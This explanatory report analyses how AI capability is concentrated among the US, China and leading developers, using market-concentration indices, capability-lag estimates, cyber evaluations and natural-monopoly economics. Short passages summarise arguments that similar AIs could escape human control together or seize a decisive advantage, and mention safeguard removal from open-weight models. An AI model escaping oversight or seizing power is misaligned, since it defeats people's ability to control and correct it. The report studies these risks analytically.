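# State and corporate competition and the concentration of AI capability

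## What is being concentrated, and among whom

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. They are expensive to make, and the same model can write software, assist scientific research and help an army plan an operation, so governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets. AI capability is concentrated to the extent that few parties can make such models or decide who uses them. The subject draws on economics and international relations, and also on an older and more speculative literature about whether a sufficiently advanced AI, or its owner, could come to dominate everyone else.

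### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each node of the network affects the next. The developer runs a training algorithm that adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, rather than writing them by hand. A developer here means any organisation that trains its own models, whether a company, a state body or a consortium.

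The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or answers that a program verifies as correct, such as proofs or working code. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. Finally, developers add software such as a chat window, filters, web access and tools that let the model carry out tasks by itself. The experts estimate that the resources needed to develop a leading system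 from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, matters as much after training as during it. A model's weights are easy to copy, so a developer can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Models also solve harder problems when they can work for longer before answering, which uses more compute. If two organisations have the same weights, the one with more chips therefore has more capability, and may run a million copies while the other runs a few hundred.

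The US research organisation RAND defines a model's weights as all the learnable parameters that training produces, and treats them as the core of the model's capabilities. They are the combined product of data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking or paying anyone, train it further, or remove its safeguards. Most US developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models, so customers can send questions and receive answers but never receive the weights. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot recall them afterwards.

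A thief who took a model's weights would have only that model. Making the next one takes know-how, which is much harder to secure. According to a separate RAND report on algorithmic insights, these insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep weights on a few secure servers. The insights are also very valuable. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so after a year the same chips could do the work of nearly three times as many.

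### System, company and state

Writers on the concentration of AI capability often conflate three claims. The first is that a single AI, or many copies of it working towards the same ends, has capabilities that no other AI can match. The second is that one company owns the best models. The third is that one government has jurisdiction over the companies, data centres or chips on which the best models depend.

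AI can be concentrated in one country, one company or one system, and these don't always occur together. Suppose that five companies sell equally good models, and all have their offices and data centres in the same country. A competition lawyer would see a healthy market, but a neighbouring country's foreign minister would see a monopoly, because the host government could bind all five companies with a single order. Now suppose that one company supplies the whole world, but with a hundred specialised tools, such as one for designing proteins and another for scheduling trains, each of little use outside its own task. Ownership would be almost completely concentrated, but there would be no dominant system.

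AI use can also be concentrated in one model even when there are many providers. Fifty countries might each have their own provider, all running copies of the same open-weight model. No company or state would dominate, but any flaw in that model would be present in all fifty countries. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem against the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. He argued that if they are slight modifications of one template, they may all escape human control for the same reason. He also suggested that a single actor might be better placed than many rivals to build a set of AIs with balanced abilities, though its AIs would probably be more alike.

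A high market share is evidence about companies, but it is weak evidence about whether one AI system is increasing its lead over the others, and no evidence about which government could shut the company down.

### The main actors

Private firms lead AI development in the United States. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. It contrasts the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year with the more than $109 billion that US private investors put into AI in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out military research but counts every kind of private AI investment. Even so, the gap is more than thirty to one, so private investment would still be larger after substantial corrections. Nuclear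 physics, space exploration and the internet all grew out of public money, and officials in those fields understood the technology they were funding. Segal notes that AI companies understand their technology better than the people who regulate it.

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are also companies, and several publish their model weights. Their relationship to the state is different, however. Segal describes a policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of technologies with both civilian and military uses to the armed forces, and says the Communist Party sets long-term strategy even where its interests differ from the companies'.

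Both groups depend on chip suppliers. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that developers use to train models, though Google designs its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A supplier can influence who is able to train frontier models without training one itself.

Defence and intelligence agencies have unusual leverage as customers. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Segal, US forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran at the time. The Pentagon evidently still relied on Anthropic when it penalised the company.

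Most countries have no frontier developer. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by becoming strong in some part of the supply chain, such as data centres, energy or talent. Many of them speak of sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a state controls or can rely on without foreign permission. Segal doubts that they can achieve this, let alone that poorer countries can, if frontier models continue to require huge amounts of energy, compute and capital.

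### Building, owning, having access and denying it

These states fear losing AI models that they use but do not own. Building a model takes chips, data and know-how. Owning one means holding its weights and having the right to decide what happens to them. A customer with access can use the model on the owner's terms. The power to deny access is separate from these, and a party may have it without having built or owned a model.

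The events of June 2026 showed unusually clearly that these powers are separate. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company was already restricting Mythos to a small group because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut both off for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied.

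Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and disagreed with the order. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was also restricting a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

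Anthropic had built the models and held the weights throughout, but for eighteen days its customers' access depended on the decisions of a government department. This is evidence of concentration in a state, and it would be equally strong evidence if there were ten American developers instead of a few.

When NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, the US government was deciding which member countries could use the models most capable in cyber operations. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European impatience with this arrangement. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments increasingly seek a say in when developers release frontier systems and who may use them. Companies can also refuse access themselves. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither firm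 would give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Segal thinks companies could go further and cut off weaker states during a dispute over taxes or content moderation, though no case supports this so far.

Denying access to a model does not work if anyone can download its weights or a rival has already stolen them. When denial does work, the harm depends on how much worse the next best model is. A ministry cut off from Fable 5 would only be inconvenienced if it could switch to something nearly as good, but losing access could cripple its cyber defences if the nearest substitute were two years behind. The effect of denial therefore depends largely on the capability lag, the time between a leader reaching some level of capability and a follower matching it.

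### Singletons, polarity and decisive strategic advantage

Most of the vocabulary for extreme concentration comes from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

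A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one whose intelligence far exceeds that of humans) if nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads across the world because its adherents favour one another and outsiders benefit from joining. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of people and organisations pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Every version can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

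A singleton is therefore different from rule by a small group. Bostrom returned to this point in 2017, saying that one can oppose a small group's capturing the future and still want a singleton. He sees the danger as a bad singleton with nothing outside it. A country with a ruinous system today may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or learn from its neighbours, but none of these could correct a singleton.

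Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. This is weak evidence about present-day AI developers, because the prediction has no date, a democratic world federation could fulfil it, and the trend might just as well stop at two or three large blocs. He also says that surveillance makes a singleton easier to form, while cryptography makes some kinds harder. He mentions in passing that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, which is more relevant to present-day developers.

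A lead of that size is a decisive strategic advantage, the subject of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means an advantage sufficient for complete world domination, which depends on what everyone else has. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating others may be a much higher bar than threatening to destroy them. A nuclear-armed state can threaten a rival with ruin and still have no means of governing it. Similarly, an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Having the advantage is also different from being a singleton, since its holder might decline to use it, and states could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them had ever been far ahead.

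In international relations, a system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on how many states have preponderant power. Many scholars call the years after the Cold War unipolar, though the United States could not dictate to every other country, so unipolarity falls well short of a singleton. Segal is also counting states when he calls the present AI world bipolar. Some writers on AI count machines instead. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, calls an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. The terms can be used at any level if the writer states which one. Unipolar then means that there is one centre of power at that level, and multipolar that there are several, with none able to dominate the rest.

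### One dominant system or many tools

Some forces push towards one dominant AI system and others towards many tools. These outcomes differ in kind as well as in number. A tool does a bounded job on request, and the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed roughly a world of such tools, which he calls AI services. But several developers could also produce powerful, general systems that compete with one another, and these would not be tools. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", a few distinct AIs in a semi-stable equilibrium, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many, with a sliding scale between them. Evidence that no single system will win is therefore not enough to establish which of these outcomes would follow.

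*What is an AI singleton?* lists several forces that make a single dominant AI more likely, including a monopoly over AI development, a fast takeoff (a rapid jump from modest to overwhelming capability) and incentives to seize power. It lists decentralised development as making one less likely. Naming these forces is much easier than establishing how strong each one is and whether it acts on systems, companies or states.

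Bostrom approaches that problem by looking at the algorithms, compute and data that go into a model. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data. Money buys compute and governments can to some extent control it, so a race decided by hardware favours those who are already rich and powerful, including states. A race decided by a secret algorithmic breakthrough could go to a single company or a small group. The outcome also depends on how openly developers share their work. When they keep everything to themselves, each must make every discovery alone, which gives large organisations an advantage more than proportionate to their size. Where ideas circulate freely and chips are plentiful, the winner may need to add only one last insight, and a small team has a better chance of being the one to find it.

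## How concentrated AI capability is in 2026

Dozens of companies trained capable AI models in 2026, but the three with the highest-scoring models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all American. Concentration also depends on how far behind the other developers are, which counting companies or countries doesn't show. Capability would be much less concentrated among twenty developers within a month of one another than if one leader were years ahead of the other nineteen.

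### Shares of models and usage

Economists and competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They express each participant's share of a market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 combined. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, equivalent to fewer than six equal firms.

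Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of AI production and found far more concentration in chips and minerals than in models. The sample of models comes from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and contains 164 releases for 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them (48.2%), which contributes 2,320 points to the index, and American organisations released 68 (41.5%), which contributes 1,719. Together the two countries account for about 4,040 points. The other 17 models would add at most 107 points, if they all came from one country. The total is about what the index would be if two and a half countries had equal shares.

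Measured this way, concentration by country has risen from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional because it covers only 23 models, released up to July. With so few models, a single release can noticeably change the index. For example, a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives 5,539. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by about 340 points.

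Concentration is much lower among companies. The index for developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares of the releases. For usage, Akimitsu used figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. The usage index was about 1,150 in July 2026, equivalent to about nine equal suppliers, and the largest supplier had 19%. Both indices are well below 1,800, even though two governments have jurisdiction over the developers of nine in ten of the models.

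These indices give every release equal weight, regardless of the model's capability. A list of 164 models from a single year must include many that were well behind the best. Epoch AI also ranks models by capability, and on that ranking every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. If only those models counted, the country index would be 10,000, and China's share would be zero instead of 48%. Counting only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with equal shares, would raise the company index to 3,333, nearly seven times the figure for all developers.

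Counting only the leading developers overstates concentration, because a model a few months behind the best is good enough for most customers. The number of suppliers to count depends on what the buyer needs. An office that wants to summarise documents has twenty or more suppliers, but an army or a cyber agency that needs the strongest model available may have three.

Usage data has other problems. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July, against 33% for American developers, but Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, which makes American companies' share look smaller than it is. It also leaves out companies that run downloaded open-weight models on their own servers, which makes the American share look larger. OpenRouter's users probably also care more about price than most people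 do and switch models more readily.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in early October, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and OpenRouter doesn't weight them by revenue or by the difficulty of the work. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to their faster, cheaper models. The popularity of these two is good evidence that Chinese companies can win customers, but weak evidence about who has the most capable model.

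### Measuring a lag in months

To measure a capability lag, researchers score a follower's model, find the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as high, and count the days since. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had by then reached 368.

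A follower's measured lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, and grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. The lag also depends on which of the leader's models is used for comparison, because models come out weeks or months apart and a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Raschka counts back to the first proprietary model that equalled or beat the follower's score, which gives a shorter lag than counting back to the last one that scored lower.

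*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports two measures of the lag that people often confuse. The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the second is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The second requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of eleven months and about twice the backward-looking figure. That forecast now looks too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index in November, and Epoch AI rates Fable 5.1 higher than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. However, the indices differ, so the comparison is imperfect.

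All of this depends on the score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of different difficulty. Models take the place of students and tasks take the place of exam questions. In the simplest version, a model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

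p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Researchers can compare models that were given different tests, as long as the tests overlap, by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. They define the two so that a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, then find the values that best fit all the observed results. Epoch AI's version of this method also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger from weaker models.

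On this scale, Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, compared with three months and about 7 points in its October 2025 estimate. For Chinese models, it gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The two averages are compatible because they cover different periods, and because the Chinese figure includes closed models while the open-weight figure includes models from any country.

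Measuring a gap in months can also understate it. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the leaders improve quickly, a follower can stay four months behind while the capability gap grows.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the effect of private tests

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the five areas equally and committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them for their results. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

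On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro lagged by only two months and was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI itself found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, slightly better than Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a reasoning test whose questions are mostly secret, the three models scored 46%, 63% and 79% respectively.

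There are at least two explanations. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train on similar problems, so a high score may partly reflect practice. The mathematics problems have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones, since all the models score above 90%. Private tests avoid the problem of practice, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or representative. I still expect private results to predict performance on unfamiliar work better than the results a developer selects.

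CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the lag also varies by subject. When Z.ai released this open-weight model in June, its overall ability matched that of a US model from six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

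### Cyber tests and Kimi K3

Governments are particularly interested in cyber ability because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be good at breaking into networks. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The other is a simulated attack on a company's network, in which the model must plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself.

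On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Open-weight models may also struggle on the network for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as losing track of a long plan.

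The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July produced much wider disagreement about how far China lags behind the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages) on the comparison site Arena. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cited an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, who concluded that China had caught up. The blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

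scaling01 applied the same method to two indices and estimated Kimi K3's lag at about 1.5 months using Artificial Analysis and 5.3 months using a preliminary ECI score. Kimi K3 is very good at short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI calculation included FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agents and none tested cybersecurity.

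The British and American institutes filled that gap a week after the release. In the 32-step simulated network attack, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached 28.5. The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. The US models became able to run any code they chose in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

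The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and they based their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on the Chrome test alone. The results show that a model can lead the world in designing web pages and still be far behind in attacking software. A model that is behind could still do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders.

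### What a gap of 2.7% means

Some writers express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. According to China Daily, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The comparison uses ratings from Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The gap was 39 rating points. On this kind of scale, the expected win rate of the higher-rated model is

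1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

In head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties, voters would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% rating gap means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any win rate.

Arena also differs from CAISI's tests in that it measures which answer voters prefer, often on everyday requests that both models handle well. A model that fails at long or difficult tasks may lose few votes, so a 56% win rate is compatible with a lag of several months on hard problems.

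The same caution applies to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, also reported in China Daily, that the gap fell from 15% in early 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford had already measured a gap of 2.7% in March, so the two series must use different scales, and the downward trend within one series is more informative than its level.

### Effort, money and who runs the tests

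Scores depend on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort of this kind for open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. By contrast, thezvi notes that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, at which it typically used many more tokens than its American rivals did in similar tests.

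Comparing models at the same number of tokens ignores differences in token prices. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about seventy times. On tasks where one success in many attempts is enough, a cheaper model would fare better in a comparison at equal cost than in one at equal tokens.

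Safeguards also complicate the comparison. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the US models without the outer filters that block dangerous requests. That is the right way to measure what American developers have, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. For a user whom American companies would refuse, the practical lag in cyber ability is therefore shorter than the measured lag and could even be negative.

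The organizations that produce these figures often have a stake in them. Developers want customers, China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, and CAISI is part of the department that restricts American AI exports. These interests are a reason to examine the methods closely, but they don't show that any result is wrong. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but they collaborate, so their agreement is useful but not fully independent evidence. Epoch AI and Raschka, who work for neither government, also find that Chinese and open-weight models are months behind.

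| Source | Follower | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subject areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall; cyber only | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
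| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis; ECI | 1.5 months; 5.3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber version of ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3 months |

The most recent estimates of the lag still vary by subject. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the best closed models had reached 171. This lag is no shorter than the one AISI found in July, probably because the closed models released in April brought an unusually large jump in cyber ability. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, the lag in December was about three months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave a similar figure of two to three months in China Daily.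 A range of three to seven months fits the autumn evidence, with everyday coding near the bottom and cyberattacks near the top. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any lead developers have in unreleased ones.

Followers still have powerful tools despite a lag of this length. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

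### A few American leaders and many Chinese challengers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, by contrast, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many smaller companies.

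Some Chinese developers had unlikely origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year its models accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained without Nvidia chips, and was among OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. In November 2025, after testing an earlier Kimi model, CAISI had already remarked on the growing number of strong Chinese developers.

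Gul plausibly argues that this breadth protects China, because one or two companies can fail without removing the country from the race. But the comparison is uneven, because it includes only American companies at the frontier but Chinese companies with any serious model. In Epoch AI's scores from May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were between 155 and 159, while those from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were between 150 and 152. The US had at least as many companies at that level as China. China's advantage is in the number of companies a few months behind, including among open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

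A foreign government can download and keep models from several Chinese suppliers. American models are better, but they come from fewer companies, all subject to the same government. The leading American company's position is less secure than the country's. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported ECI scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Weeks later Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the October record. That lead was smaller than the eight-point gap between open and closed models in the spring.

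## Why training costs limit the number of developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can overtake one another within months, but few other companies can join them, because each attempt to train a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything. This cost limits the number of companies directly, but affects states only through whether their companies or governments can pay. It is also no reason to expect one AI system to outgrow the rest, since a single company can train several.

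### A large expense before the first sale

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) divides the cost of a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses, into three parts. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, the same whether the model serves one customer or a hundred million. Adapting the model to each field, such as medicine, adds a smaller fixed cost. Each answer the model generates then adds a small computing cost.

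If training costs F and each answer costs c, the average cost of q answers is

F/q + c

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells 10 billion answers must charge 11 cents for each to break even, while one that sells a trillion needs to charge only 1.1 cents. Economists call this an economy of scale, and it puts a newcomer with few customers at a disadvantage.

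Pre-training also creates economies of scope, because the same model can edit reports, check computer code and plan holidays. A company that has paid for pre-training can therefore enter a second business for the price of adapting its model. A rival that wants only the second business must also pay for pre-training or build on someone else's model.

The cost of answering users' queries has become much more important as use has grown. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, compared with about $100 million to train GPT-4 and a speculative $1 billion for GPT-5. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do (OECD, *Artificial Intelligence markets*). Being big gives a developer less of an advantage when a larger share of its costs rises with use.

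### Are foundation models a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, then

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second line between the same two towns doubles the cost of the track without carrying more passengers. Foundation models look similar. If training a model costs F and serving each of Q queries costs c, one developer serving everybody spends F + cQ. Two developers with equally good models spend 2F + cQ between them to provide the same service, because each pays for its own training run.

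Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs aren't enough to make a natural monopoly. They imagine a ping-pong ball factory. Once it reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. This comparison doesn't work very well for AI because model weights, unlike factories and data centres, don't reach capacity. A developer that needs more capacity can rent more chips and copy its weights onto them, whereas a new rival has to train a model first.

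Their argument about proportion is better. OpenAI took in more than $13 billion in 2025, so an extra $1 billion training run would be a modest expense in a market of that size. A second model could plausibly earn back its cost, which a second railway might never do. Foundation models fit the strict definition of a natural monopoly if they are interchangeable, but customers may be willing to pay for the duplication if competition brings them lower prices or a better choice of models.

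*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 RAND study by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, uses five criteria to assess whether the market for pre-trained models meets the conditions for natural monopoly: economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs, network effects and a homogeneous product. These models clearly have the first two. Training is also largely a sunk cost, meaning money a company can't get back if it leaves the market. A failed developer can sell its chips, but a model that nobody wants has little resale value.

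The evidence on network effects is weaker. A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others, as on a social network. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the idea to AI because users generate data that developers can use to improve their models, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can gain more from extra data than the leader if the returns to data diminish quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress since late 2024 has depended mostly on reinforcement learning in virtual environments, which a company can build without any customers.

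How similar the leading AI models are depends on the task. In September 2024, voters on a popular ranking would have preferred the top model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 52% of the time. Korinek and Vipra called the leading models close substitutes. Models still differ considerably on harder tasks, as the tests of Kimi K3 on web design and cyberattacks showed.

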